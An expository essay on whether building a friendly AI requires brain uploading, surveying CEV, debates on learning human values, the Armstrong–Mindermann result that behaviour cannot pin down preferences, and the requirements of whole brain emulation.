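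If only the AI needs the model, Friendly AI could still be uploading-hard, because the AI might have to make upload-quality copies of people to learn its goal. But the argument would lose most of its practical importance, because the researchers would not have to wait for anyone to perfect brain scanning, and someone choosing between the two projects would have no reason to begin with uploading.

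### Pointing the AI at people

Yudkowsky always meant CEV to work by indirect specification, and in *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008) he complained that readers kept missing this. The programmers set the AI's values by "an extremely meta operation" rather than by giving it a list of good things such as libertarianism, socialism or happiness. The AI works out the stable positions that humanity's values might reach on reflection, then replaces its own code with whatever has the most coherent support among them. Yudkowsky thought this also barred him from programming in his own ideal, a superintelligence that sets up a world with better rules and then fades into the background.

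In *Mirrors and Paintings*, an essay from the same year, Yudkowsky argues that the AI should start from the state of human brains. It might scan them neuron by neuron without damaging them, or infer their state "with superhuman precision from external behavior". Either way, it would not rely on people's own guesses about what is right, which he considers too unreliable. Scanning every neuron is much of what uploading requires, while an AI that studies behaviour might learn what someone cares about without reconstructing her brain, although behaviour alone may leave her values uncertain.

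Pointing an AI at people does not specify what it should look for. One reader of the essay proposed pointing it at the most violent people and telling it not to do what they do. Another replied that everyone who ever committed genocide was breathing at the time, so the instruction does not distinguish their harmful behavior from their harmless behavior. It would be better to have the AI find out how these people differ from people in general and report the difference, so that the programmers could tell it what to avoid. This specifies what to look for, but it assumes that the AI can already tell people from everything else.

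CEV has the same difficulty. A brain contains habits, fears and mistakes as well as values, and a scan doesn't label which is which. Yudkowsky acknowledges that calling a procedure "volition-extrapolating" doesn't mean it extrapolates volition. Someone could give that name to a procedure that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and interprets the waving of the leaves. Fred would object, but the researchers need to be able to say what is wrong with that procedure and right about their own, which requires at least the beginnings of a theory of values.

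The researchers must also make some choices that depend on their own values. The economist Robin Hanson, then debating Yudkowsky, argued in a comment that a preference for a procedure is still a preference. A man who loves whichever woman a panel of judges selects has a preference of his own, just as a man who loves Suzy does. Many people might not welcome an AI that imposed the results of somebody else's favourite procedure. Yudkowsky answered that a person who divides a pie into equal shares is acting on a value, fairness, but is not on the same moral level as a person who seizes the whole pie. That is a good defence of CEV against the charge of tyranny, but in making it Yudkowsky concedes Hanson's point. Before the AI has learned anything, somebody must decide whose wishes count, how far to extrapolate them and how much agreement to require.

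The AI must also be safe while it is still learning. It has to study people before it has a goal drawn from them, and to do so it must already be very good at neuroscience. Until it has that goal, something has to stop its research from killing people or creating conscious simulations of them. The researchers have to write these restrictions themselves, since they cannot ask a superintelligence what code they should build it with. Temporary restrictions could be far simpler than a description of everything people value, but the researchers would still need some workable definition of a person and of harm.

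### Copying a program without understanding it

In a LessWrong discussion about how widely people's values differ, participants began to dispute whether researchers need to study values at all. One argued that nobody can investigate the content of human values in a way that helps build a Friendly AI, though such work might help people choose better policies for themselves. The original poster found this almost self-contradictory, because the whole purpose of the AI is to preserve those values.

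The participant defended the claim with an analogy. You can run a program on a faster computer without figuring out what the program does, as long as you copy its machine code correctly and the new machine interprets it correctly. Similarly, an AI could adopt human values without anyone having listed or understood them.

The reply was that this assumes a great deal of knowledge. Someone might not know what an algorithm is, or which part of the object in front of them is the computer and which is the program. Perhaps nobody has discovered yet that one kind of computer can imitate another, and they aren't even sure that the hardware behaves the same way each time. That person would do better to study the object before trying to copy it.

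The defender of the analogy partly accepted this, saying that you would need to study how computers work in general, but not how to change a document's background colour in a word processor. Likewise, someone who wanted to upload a brain would study its neurons and not its beliefs. When the post's author objected that the whole project rested on unjustified assumptions about what values are, the defender went further, saying that only the finer detail could wait until later and that the mathematical structure of values was still an open problem.

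The critics also conceded something implicitly by choosing algorithms, universal computation and predictable hardware as their examples, since these are general subjects you can learn about without reading the program you want to copy. Both sides therefore agreed that researchers need a theory of what values are. The post's author thought researchers must also know which values humans have, and why, before they build anything, and the defender disagreed.

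The analogy works better for uploading than for Friendly AI. If you copy a chess program onto a faster machine, it will still play chess even if you have never learned the rules. But if you tell a second program to pursue the chess program's goal, you have to decide whether that goal is to win or to make exactly the moves the program makes, including its blunders. The machine code does not settle this. You need some way to distinguish a goal from a mistake, as Yudkowsky did when he said that Fred, who asked for box A, really wanted the box with the diamond. So copying the whole person requires the least understanding of values, while extracting only the person's goals requires a theory of what those goals are.

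Participants in the same discussion also suggested what the theory would describe. The defender distinguished *verbalised preference*, what people say they want in situations they recognise, from *formal preference*, which would rank every possible arrangement of matter. In the simplest case, a man who wants only a brick on a table has a formal preference for just that. The two kinds of preference need not look alike, just as the atomic structure of a spoon is not spoon-shaped. Another participant thought that verbalised preferences still tell us a good deal. If you see a foundation twelve feet square, you cannot tell exactly what will be built on it, but you can be confident that it will not be the Eiffel Tower.

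The defender granted that what people say is evidence, but only as naked-eye observations are evidence in physics. A theory of preference should provide better experiments, as rulers, clocks and microscopes did for physicists. If moral intuitions are observations, they can help people check an AI's work, because a theory that contradicts nearly all of them is probably wrong, even if it is right to correct a few.

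### Doing the science before building the AI

If the researchers need a theory of values anyway, they might complete the whole investigation themselves. Another LessWrong contributor, who thought CEV a brilliant idea when he came across it in 2006, proposed doing so in three steps:

1. Explain how human beings make their choices, which is a problem for cognitive neuroscience.
2. Idealise that way of choosing by its own standards, which is a problem for the theory of how an agent should evaluate its own decision-making.
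3. Build the result into an AI as its system of values.

He thought people interested in CEV were neglecting this work because they hoped to leave it to simulated humans. To show that the direct route made sense, he imagined building an AI that was friendly to the roundworm *C. elegans*. The builders would first work out how a worm decides what to do, or what it is trying to maximise, then decide how to combine the interests of many worms, and then build the AI. He expected humans to be far more difficult and to raise new kinds of question in the first two steps, but saw no fundamental difference.

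The worm is a good example of the first step, but the second barely applies to it. A worm presumably has no opinion about how it ought to make decisions, so nobody can idealise its decisions by its own standards. People do have such opinions, and these conflict. Even for simple animals, an account of their behaviour may not settle what would be good for them. One philosophical essay consists of imaginary memoirs by human beings who are aligned with ants. The first narrator builds a bridge for his colony and risks his life to spear an anteater. After describing several other kinds of alignment, the essay concludes that none seems completely satisfactory from the ants' point of view.

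The author who proposed the three steps also argued that human scientists can do anything the AI can, because any general-purpose computer can in principle do any computation. They might be much slower, and might have to repeat the work many times to match the AI's reliability. But by the same reasoning, clerks with pencils could produce tomorrow's weather forecast, though they would finish too late for it to be useful. We therefore can't conclude from this argument whether people could complete the neuroscience before somebody builds a powerful AI without it.

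His point about trust is more persuasive. If the researchers let the AI do the neuroscience, they need to know that it has discovered human morality, and not some other property of human thinking that resembles morality but differs in a crucial way. To know this, they still have to judge its methods themselves, although that may take much less work than carrying them out.

His programme, like the 2010 proposal to automate the way people think about ethics, requires a general account of how people decide, not copies of particular people. So even the most demanding version of premise 3, in which the researchers need a finished model of human values before they build the AI, does not lead directly to uploading.

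A writer on the EA Forum made a more modest case for research on people, arguing that psychology bears on some of the technical problems in AI safety. Advice on entering the field recommended mathematics and computer science and hardly mentioned psychology. One of the problems is to define human values well enough for a programmer to use the definition. Another is to keep an AI's goal intact while its understanding of the world changes. For example, an AI with the goal of making diamonds must still be able to count them after it learns that they are made of protons, neutrons and electrons. People manage this kind of transition fairly well, perhaps by moving between several incompatible models of the world, so their minds may offer a clue to how an AI could do it.

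The diamond problem applies equally to an AI whose goal refers to people. If the goal mentions what "those people" value, the AI must still identify the people and their values after it learns to describe them as neurons or atoms. With indirect specification, the researchers don't have to list the values, but they still have to make sure that the words in their instructions keep their meaning.

A commenter objected that psychology cannot define human values in the sense that matters, because it studies what people believe is good rather than what is good. The commenter thought an AI should do what is right even under a corrupt government or among racist voters. The writer answered with a version of premise 2, citing Muehlhauser and Helm's examples of moral theories that go wrong in a machine, and added that philosophers had worked on ethics for at least 2,500 years without agreeing on a theory.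 If philosophers cannot give researchers a finished definition, the researchers have to study how people apply moral concepts. This supports using psychology as a source of evidence, but the commenter is right that evidence about what people believe does not show which beliefs to correct.

The writer wanted some researchers to train in psychology, but he did not claim that psychology should replace the rest of the field. When the careers organisation 80,000 Hours replied that most newcomers would do better to learn machine learning, he agreed that it was the better choice for anyone who could study only one.

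A participant in another LessWrong discussion argued that researchers could do without a theory altogether, because parents raise decent children without one and don't have to solve morality first. He suggested giving an AI the capacity for love and empathy, leaving out the less attractive parts of human nature, and teaching it right and wrong in ordinary language. But children are born with the drives that make such teaching work. The AI's builders would have to reproduce some of those drives and omit others, so they would need to understand them far better than parents do.

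### When a person denies what the AI reports

In the same discussion, someone proposed training an AI to recognise its designer's ideals the way people train software to read handwriting. The AI would learn from examples and ask for clarification when unsure. A writer can correct the software when it reads "cat" for "cot", because she usually knows which word she wrote. But a designer may have ideals she has never put into words or is wrong about, and then nobody has the correct answer to compare with the AI's.

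A participant who had worked in software testing objected to *Mirrors and Paintings* by asking how he could become convinced that an AI had learned more about someone's wishes by scanning her brain than she could learn by introspection. If the AI reported that he really wanted to kill his father and sleep with his mother, and he denied it, the report might reveal a hidden desire or result from a software bug. He thought nobody should trust such an AI without decades of experience in which scanning and modelling had given better results than introspection.

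The first answer was to imagine that a perfect simulation of the tester was already available. This doesn't help with the objection, as the tester saw. A perfect simulation would deny the report just as the original did, and the AI's interpretation of both would remain in doubt. (Another participant asked why, if magic was allowed, they did not simply imagine a Friendly AI.)

The more serious answer was that correctness has to come from theory. The designers must have strong theoretical grounds for expecting the AI to give better answers than people, including on questions where the two disagree. Some questions will be impossible to ask a human at all. Tests would only check the theory's assumptions where possible. This led the tester to the plan, mentioned earlier, of having the AI do the brain science while the researchers spot-check it. Spot checks would be enough because the designers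 would already have proved that the AI was a good scientist. The defender of theory thought this was close, but had no idea what kind of system could fill the role.

Engineers rely on theory in a similar way. They cannot load a bridge with every possible combination of traffic, so they test samples of steel and use mechanics to calculate how the bridge will behave. But they trust mechanics because it has made correct predictions about many other structures, and no theory of human values has a comparable record. A mathematical proof would not make up for this, since it can show only that a program meets its specification, and the specification may be wrong.

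Yudkowsky's list of positions includes a warning that testing cannot guarantee that an AI has acquired the right values. He had already argued about a similar point with the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who wanted an AI to learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky quotes and disputes Hibbard's claim that such an AI would recognise expressions more accurately than people do and would not be fooled by "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces".

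Hibbard may well be right about recognition, and a test could show it, because people can tell a face from a picture of one and could check the AI's answers. But an AI can understand people well and still pursue the wrong goal. And even if the AI is accurate on expressions that people can judge, we can't infer from this how it will classify something no human has ever seen.

Yudkowsky's account of volition partly addresses disagreements between the AI and the person by distinguishing how far the AI has extrapolated. At a *short distance*, the person would readily agree once somebody explained the conclusion. If she still objects after hearing the explanation, the AI was wrong about the distance and perhaps about the conclusion. At a *medium distance*, the conclusion would seem obvious to her in retrospect, but only after long education and argument. At a *long distance*, she would find the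 conclusion incomprehensible, so her opinion could not be used to test it.

Yudkowsky is cautious about people extrapolating each other's wishes. If Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, Yudkowsky treats that as final, and he thinks nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's true wishes. In his view, people are too unreliable at extrapolating and too fond of interfering in one another's lives. He allows an AI to go further because he expects it to extrapolate better, but the tester wants him to demonstrate that it would.

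The design does limit the damage from conclusions that nobody can check. A long extrapolation has much less power to make the AI act than to make it refrain. Suppose there is an 80% probability that people's distant, wiser selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can understand. Yudkowsky does not think the AI should fill people's lives with cheesecake, although it probably should stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. If the extrapolation is mistaken, people will at worst have some unnecessary cheesecake. The rule could still be harmful if the AI mistakenly forbade something important.

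### Finding out which of them is wrong

A little arithmetic shows how far testing can go. Suppose the AI and a person answer a long series of yes-or-no questions about what she values. She is wrong with probability *p* and the AI is wrong with probability *a*, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, so the proportion of disagreements is

*p*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *p*).

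If the tester is wrong 10% of the time and the AI 1% of the time, they disagree on 10.8% of the questions, and the AI is right in about 92% of those cases. Swapping the two error rates doesn't change how often they disagree, but the AI is then right in only about 8% of the disagreements. The tester could therefore run ten thousand scans, find about 1,080 disagreements and still not know whether they were mostly insights or mostly bugs.

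A third source of evidence can break the tie. It might be the person's own verdict after she has lived with the result for a year. Suppose this verdict is wrong 5% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of the others. It will disagree with her original answers on 14% of the questions and with the AI on 5.9%. The tester can observe all three rates of disagreement without knowing any of the correct answers. If each source is right more often than not, the AI's error rate *a* follows from

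(1 − 2*a*)² = (1 − 2 × 0.108)(1 − 2 × 0.059) / (1 − 2 × 0.14) = 0.9604.

The square root is 0.98, so *a* is 1%. The tester can now conclude that most of the disagreements were the person's mistakes.

The weak point of this method is that the person's later verdict may not be independent. After living with a decision for a year, she still has most of the blind spots she had before, and people often grow to like what they have, so she may repeat her earlier mistakes. She may also repeat the AI's mistakes if it has had a chance to influence her.

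That second danger may grow as AI becomes better at explaining people to themselves. *Know thyself*, an essay on the Substack Strange Cities, predicts an AI-powered mirror that lets users see much more of their own thinking. It could learn from far more examples than the best human professional ever sees, and perhaps from brain scans taken while people talked to it. Such a mirror might resolve some disputes by showing a person the evidence for a desire she had denied, so that she could check a conclusion she couldn't check before.

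However, her agreement would be weak evidence unless she would have rejected a false account. The men who explained why they had chosen a photograph they had turned down accepted a false account of their own preferences. Researchers could guard against this by mixing invented reports with the AI's real ones and comparing how often people accepted each kind. If people accepted both equally often, their agreement would show only that the reports were convincing.

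Researchers could also try the method on subjects whose goals they already know. They might write a thousand simple programs with different objectives, give each one faults that make it pursue its objective badly, and ask the AI to recover the objectives. An AI that mistook a chess program's blunders for its aims would not be ready to interpret a human. Success would be encouraging but limited evidence, because people may not have definite objectives as the programs do.

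The researchers need some knowledge of people to check the AI's work, but it can be much rougher than the AI's own model. They can reject an AI that would fill the solar system with smiley faces if they know only that nearly everyone would be appalled. They can be fairly sure of many similar judgements without a brain scan. Subtler questions don't require an upload either, but they do require a theory that explains why the AI should be right where people are wrong, and independent evidence from people wherever the researchers can get it.

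People with only a rough knowledge of human values will not catch every serious mistake in the AI's model of them. If the model left out consciousness, almost anyone could point out the error if asked about a world of cheerful-looking machines that felt nothing. But someone would first have to think of asking, or the AI would have to describe the world it planned to create clearly enough for people to notice what was missing.

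## Whether a perfect model of a person would reveal what that person values

The difference between "uploading-hard" and "uploading-complete" is premise 6, that uploads would suffice for making an AI friendly. This issue came up in the LessWrong discussion where someone told a software tester to imagine a perfect simulation of himself. Another participant complained that if Friendly AI has to wait for full brain scans, somebody will almost certainly build another kind of AI first. Someone replied that reducing Friendly AI, a problem of philosophy and mathematics, to uploading, a problem of technology, would itself be "an astonishing breakthrough". Premise 6 assumes this reduction, and the reply implies that nobody has found it.

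Suppose engineers have a flawless simulation of a woman and can predict what she would do in any situation. An AI could use the simulation to imitate her, but it would then make all her mistakes. *What is ambitious value learning?* describes a higher aim, which is to learn a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes) that captures what people care about, so that a capable AI can do better for them than they could do for themselves. A perfect simulation of Fred would pick box A every time, but to do better for him, the AI also has to know that he wants the diamond.

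### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that perfect prediction does not supply this knowledge. Their subject is *inverse reinforcement learning*, the branch of machine learning that infers someone's goals from her behaviour. They describe a person in three parts:

- Her *policy*, π, is what she does in each possible situation.
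- Her *reward function*, *R*, gives a number between −1 and 1 for how much she values each action in each situation.
- Her *planner*, *p*, is whatever turns her values into actions, including her reasoning, her biases and her forgetfulness.

A planner *p* takes a reward function *R* and produces a policy π, so *p*(*R*) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI already knows π perfectly. To find *R*, the AI must work out how much of π comes from the reward function and how much from the planner.

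Suppose the woman takes a slice of cake whenever anyone offers her one. Here are three accounts of why.

| Account of the woman | Value of taking cake | Value of refusing | How she chooses | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She likes cake and acts rationally | 1 | 0 | Picks the higher value | Takes it |
| She hates cake and always does the opposite of what serves her | −1 | 0 | Picks the lower value | Takes it |
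| She wants nothing and takes cake by reflex | 0 | 0 | Ignores the values | Takes it |

The same trick works for her whole life. We can assign a value of 1 to whatever she does in each situation and 0 to everything else, and a planner that picks the highest value will reproduce her policy exactly. If every 1 becomes −1 and the planner picks the lowest value, the policy is the same. A planner that ignores values and just outputs her policy also fits. Asking her whether she likes cake doesn't settle the matter, because her answer is also behaviour, and a woman who hated cake but always acted against her own interests would say she loved it.

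A one-line proof shows that every reward function fits her policy. Someone could claim that she cares only about counting blades of grass, and pair this with a planner that produces her policy whatever she cares about.

Such an ambiguity would be harmless in physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares general relativity with a rival theory that makes identical predictions. An engineer can use either, because only the predictions matter. But an AI that adopted the woman's values would give her cake on the first account, keep it from her on the second, and have no goal on the third.

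Caution does not remove the risk. Suppose the AI must serve the woman either cake or fruit. If it serves cake, and she values cake at −1 and fruit at 1, she loses 2 points. Tossing a coin reduces the worst expected loss to 1, and no other rule does better. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result that, whatever the AI does, some reward function that fits the woman's behaviour makes its choice at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

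### Why the simplest account need not be the right one

When several explanations fit the facts equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity does not pick out the right explanation here, even though a woman who likes cake sounds simpler than one who hates it and works against herself. They measure simplicity by program length (Kolmogorov complexity).

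No account can be much shorter than the policy, because applying the account's planner to its reward produces the policy and takes very little extra code. The three accounts in the table are also hardly longer than the policy, since a few lines of code turn a program for the policy into any of them.

As an invented example, suppose the shortest program for the woman's policy has 1,000,000 bits, applying a planner to a reward takes 100 bits, and the few extra lines take at most 200. Then every account has at least 999,900 bits, and these three have at most 1,000,200 each. The true account might have 1,050,000, because it also has to record which of her actions are mistakes and how serious they are. A simplicity rule typically halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so it would give the true account almost no probability.

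Simplicity also fails to distinguish the woman's values from their exact opposite. If we start with the right planner and reward, reverse the sign of every reward, and have the planner reverse it back before using it, her behaviour is unchanged and the program's length changes by only a few bits.

These results depend on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the true account is written as the single symbol 0, making it the shortest, but only if they already knew which account was true. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their results to "reasonable" languages, in which operations like reversing a sign take little code. They also show that the simplicity rule still fails when it counts a program's running time as well as its length.

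Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the true account of a person is much longer than the simplest ones. One reason they give is that human biases are so detailed. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods. A full account of a person would have to include the size of this effect for each kind of product, and it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, both across and within cultures, and some change their minds when an experimenter argues with them. Philosophers have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without agreeing on one.

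There may still be a short theory that everyone has missed. If so, Occam's razor would be less misleading than Armstrong and Mindermann think, but the reversed account would be just as short, so the AI would need some other reason to reject it.

### The part of the problem that uploads would solve

Observers can be unsure about a person's goals even if that person is perfectly rational. Suppose a man walks to work through a park every morning. He may love the park, or it may be on the shortest route. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a precise version of this ambiguity. Suppose his reward also included a bonus for entering the park and a matching penalty for leaving it. The two would cancel out, so his best route would stay the same and his behaviour would not reveal the change.

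Experiments can remove most of this doubt. If the council opens a shorter street and he still walks through the park, he probably likes the park. Such experiments are slow and expensive with real people, but engineers could run a flawless simulation of the man in as many different towns as they liked. Uploading would therefore help a lot with the ordinary ambiguity, but not with the cake, because all three accounts predict the same behavior from the woman in every possible environment.

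### Assumptions about human rationality

People constantly work out what others want, and they often reach the same conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions* because observation alone cannot justify them. They think builders will have to put some of them into the AI.

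Assuming that people are rational can work very well when it is nearly true. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys methods from economics and machine learning that infer preferences by treating people as rational, apart from random disturbances. One team applied such a method to 110 million trips in Google Maps and estimated how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The model had 360 million parameters, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. Most travellers presumably choose sensible routes, and a mistake about their preferences delays them by a few minutes.

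The usual assumption is *Boltzmann rationality*. A Boltzmann-rational person sometimes makes a worse choice, but the worse it is, the less often she makes it, so the pattern of her errors shows how strongly she prefers one thing to another. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) examines what an observer can infer about someone who is still learning to get what she wants. If he assumes only that her results approach the best possible ones in the long run, he can work out only her favourite action in each situation. He may know that she wants cake most, but not whether she prefers fruit to soup. If he assumes Boltzmann rationality, he can estimate her whole reward function, and the paper puts a limit on his error. The paper also acknowledges that this assumption does not describe people well, since a perfect Boltzmann chooser would have to know exactly how good each action was.

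Real people make the same mistake again and again, and an AI that expects only random errors will take the mistake for a preference. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) works this out for choices between pairs of options. In its model, a choice depends on how much more a person values one option, how closely she is paying attention, and which option she takes by default:

log-odds of choosing cake = attention × (value of cake − value of fruit) + default.

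The log-odds are ln(*q* / (1 − *q*)), where *q* is the probability that she chooses cake. If she chooses it 73% of the time, the log-odds are about 1, which several explanations fit. She may value cake one unit more than fruit, with attention at 1 and no default. She may value fruit one unit more, while a habit of taking whatever is at the front of the counter adds 2 in favour of cake, since 1 × (−1) + 2 = 1. Or she may be paying no attention, so her values have no effect and the default accounts for all of the log-odds. Any values can fit her choices if the default is set to match. The paper proves that, without further assumptions, neither a larger neural network nor more recorded choices would be enough to tell which explanation is correct.

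This is the cake problem again, with ordinary human failings in place of a woman who always acts against her interests. If we assume that people have goals and usually make some progress towards them, we can reject the claims that she always acts against her interests or that she acts purely by reflex. But that assumption is not enough to tell whether a man on a diet who takes the cake has changed his mind or given in to temptation. Most of the hard questions about human values are like this one, and to answer them the AI needs a much more detailed theory of when people go wrong.

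Robots that learn from demonstrations already have this difficulty. If a person shows a robot how to carry a cup and moves the cup over a laptop, either she does not mind the risk or she was not thinking about the laptop. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) points out that a robot cannot tell which is true from the demonstrations. Its robot explains in words what it has inferred, so that the person can correct it. The method assumes that her corrections are sincere and informed, which is reasonable for questions like whether to carry a cup over a laptop.

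Assumptions can also come from how a person's values relate to one another. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that people use reasoning to derive some of their values from other values they hold, so an AI could infer values from other values as well as from behaviour. If the dieter cares a great deal about living to see his grandchildren grow up, his eating the cake is somewhat more likely to have been a lapse. The AI still has to establish a few of his values in some other way before it can derive the rest.

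*R* may also be the wrong kind of thing to look for. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that a utility function leaves out the possibility that some values are incommensurable, meaning no common scale can measure them against each other. If someone's loyalty to her family and her love of her work are incommensurable, assigning a single number to each action will not represent what she values, however well the AI knows her.

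### Looking inside the simulation

An upload contains both a person's policy and the process that produces their behaviour, and two people who behave alike may have different thoughts. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which knowing those thoughts helps to identify what a person values. Alice is playing poker with Bob and holds a full house. Bob can beat her only if he has the two remaining tens, but he is betting very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and have concluded from his manner that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites, and both explain the call.

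If Alice were a computer program, her code could show whether she was trying to win or lose. One version of the program calculates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The other calculates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. The theorem about policies therefore does not rule out reading a person's values from an upload.

A programmer has labelled the variables in Alice's code, but the neurons in a brain have no labels, so researchers would have to find out which activity represents the player's chance of winning. They might look for a signal that rises and falls with the real odds over many hands, much as neuroscientists do today, and a simulation would let them record every neuron.

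Someone with a perfect model of a person would still have to decide which of the things in it were that person's values. Butlin (2021), in *AI alignment and human reward*, points out that people value things in several ways. They have desires and preferences of various kinds and, if their brains use reinforcement learning, reward functions as well. A smoker's brain may produce a strong reward signal when he inhales, while he wishes he had never started. The model would include both, but somebody would have to decide whether the AI should serve the reward signal or the wish, and knowing everything about his neurons might not settle the question.

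### Armstrong's plan for building a utility function

Armstrong later proposed an answer in a research agenda that Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) presents as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning. The AI does most of the inferring, but people supply the assumptions. The most important assumption is that a person's preferences are found in the mental models she uses to think about the world. Armstrong acknowledges that this is a choice and that the facts don't require it.

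Armstrong's basic unit is the *partial preference*, which compares two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor, and is weighted by how strongly the person feels. Nobody has more than a few of these in mind at once, so the AI has to work out which ones the person would form if asked a short question. The questions must be brief and ordinary, because a long conversation could create preferences that the person did not have before. Armstrong gives less weight to answers about extreme situations, where the person's concepts may no longer apply.

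The AI then groups similar preferences, extends each group to cover situations she has never considered, puts them all on a common scale and adds them up. *Meta-preferences*, which are preferences about what to prefer, change the weights in this sum. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* describes the AI as starting with the highest-level meta-preferences and updating its method after each level. The result is a utility function over whole histories of the world.

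Suppose the dieter's liking for cake has a weight of 3 and his concern for his health has a weight of 2 against it. The total is 1, so the AI should let him have the cake. If he also wishes that he cared less about sweet things, and this halves the first weight to 1.5, the total becomes −0.5 and the AI should help him resist. All the information for this calculation comes from the man, but Armstrong's method partly determines whether a wish about a craving should reduce the craving's weight, and by how much.

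The agenda avoids the theorem because mental models are internal to a person and cannot be inferred from her policy. It also gives a reason to want something like an upload, because two people could behave identically in every situation and still, on Armstrong's definition, have different preferences. A model that only predicted behaviour would not reveal those preferences, however accurate it was.

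Armstrong does not think the AI needs an exact answer, though. The full utility function would draw on millions of preferences that the person never forms, and any real AI could only approximate it, but he expects even a poor approximation to avoid the worst outcomes. For example, an AI might calculate that it should end all human relationships because they can be painful, but nearly everyone would object to total loneliness, and an AI clever enough to carry out the plan would know that.

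One reader doubted the step that extends preferences to new situations. He valued pleasant conscious experiences, but he didn't know how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having one, and he did not see how machine learning could be used to find out. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning could not yet do this. He estimated at least a 10% chance that his approach would lead to a safe AI, and a 95% chance that some of the ideas would help other approaches.

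### Whether there is a single right answer

Armstrong and Mindermann write as if there is a true account of the woman that the AI has no way to identify. Charlie Steiner, a writer on LessWrong, thinks there is no such account. In *Humans aren't agents*, he starts with a thermostat that turns on a furnace when a sensor reads below a set temperature. We naturally say it wants the house to be warm, but if someone blocks the upstairs vents, it does nothing about it and behaves as if it wanted only the downstairs to be warm. Steiner thinks it would be a mistake to ask which it really wants. We can extend our description of the thermostat to cover more and more situations, until it mentions only voltages and talking about wants has become pointless.

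He thinks people are like this too. In the environment of his distant ancestors, he would have behaved like someone who wants fresh fruit and vegetables. If he is offered Doritos, he eats those instead, so it is more accurate to say he wants things that taste good. If heroin were pumped into his brain, he would act as if he wanted more heroin, and the best way to predict that would be with anatomy and chemistry. Each description works in some environments and fails in others, and none of them is the level at which his true values are found.

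In *Goodhart: Endgame*, the last part of his *Reducing Goodhart* series, Steiner considers what complete knowledge of a brain would reveal about a person's values. If someone could know the exact state of his brain and still draw different conclusions about what he wants, an AI cannot rely on there being one set of true values to find. He would have the AI learn how people want to be described, including how they want it to settle conflicts between descriptions.

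One reply was that people, unlike thermostats, can introspect about their desires, so a good model of a person has to include that ability. Steiner largely agreed, but thought that introspection is better at producing statements about what one wants than at ranking every possible state of the world. Another commenter argued that some descriptions are better than others. Anyone who assumes that the chess champion Garry Kasparov wants to win can predict that he will beat a random opponent, even without being able to predict a single move. A description that lets people predict this much from one simple assumption has presumably captured something real.

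The reply about Kasparov shows that talk of wants can be more than a convenient fiction, but it does not show that there is always a single answer about what someone wants. There may be no fact about whether the smoker's craving is part of what he values, even if there is a fact about whether he wants to be set on fire. *We don't know our own values* separates these questions, since someone can think of herself as discovering her values, and sincerely try to, whether or not there is anything definite to discover.

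If Steiner is right, the uncertainty will be worst in strange situations, where descriptions of a person's values that agree in daily life give different answers. A superintelligent AI could create many such situations, and Steiner wants it to be cautious about doing so. The uncertainty would matter less if people could agree on a range of acceptable answers, since the AI would only need to stay within it. His argument rules out a perfect score, because there is no single correct answer to score against, but an AI could still do well or badly.

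### What this means for "hard" and "complete"

A reduction allows a little extra work. Multiplication reduces to squaring even though one also has to subtract and halve, so friendliness could still reduce to uploading if interpreting the uploads were easy. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set of assumptions will be enough. If those assumptions fit on a page, premise 6 would be close to true for finding a goal. But if they have to cover every common bias and every kind of inner conflict, interpretation is a separate, large research project that a perfect brain scanner would not complete.

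Nobody has such a page yet. Uploading may therefore be necessary for Friendly AI but not enough, just as a complete recording of an unknown language may be necessary for translating it but not enough. Friendliness would then be uploading-hard but not uploading-complete.

However, the theorem doesn't support the claim that Friendly AI is as hard as uploading. An AI that learned about people from rougher models would also need assumptions, and once it had good ones it might not need uploads. Only arguments like Armstrong's, which hold that values lie in the details of thought, give a reason to model the inside of a mind, and he would accept an approximation. Defenders of premise 6 can also try to avoid needing a theory by having the simulated people work out the goal themselves.

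## What an upload requires, and how far brain emulation has come

The perfect simulation of the woman who takes cake is only a thought experiment, since nobody can make one. Calling Friendly AI as hard as uploading means little without some idea of how hard uploading is. *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes in detail what uploading would involve, drawing on a 2007 workshop in Oxford.

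### Scanning, translating and running a brain

Uploading has three stages. Engineers first scan the brain. Current methods involve preserving a dead brain with chemicals, cutting it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and imaging each slice with an electron microscope, so the scan destroys the brain. Engineers then translate the images into a model. Software lines up the slices, follows each neuron from one slice to the next, finds the synapses and estimates how each cell and synapse behaves. Finally, a computer runs the model, updating every part from moment to moment. The copy also needs a simulated body and surroundings, but simulating these takes far less computing power than simulating the brain.

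Sandberg and Bostrom think emulating a brain requires fairly little understanding of it. Engineers need a database of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part responds to its neighbours, but they don't need to know how the whole produces thought, just as they can copy a program onto a faster computer without knowing how it works. This makes uploading attractive to anyone who has lost hope of finding a theory of values.

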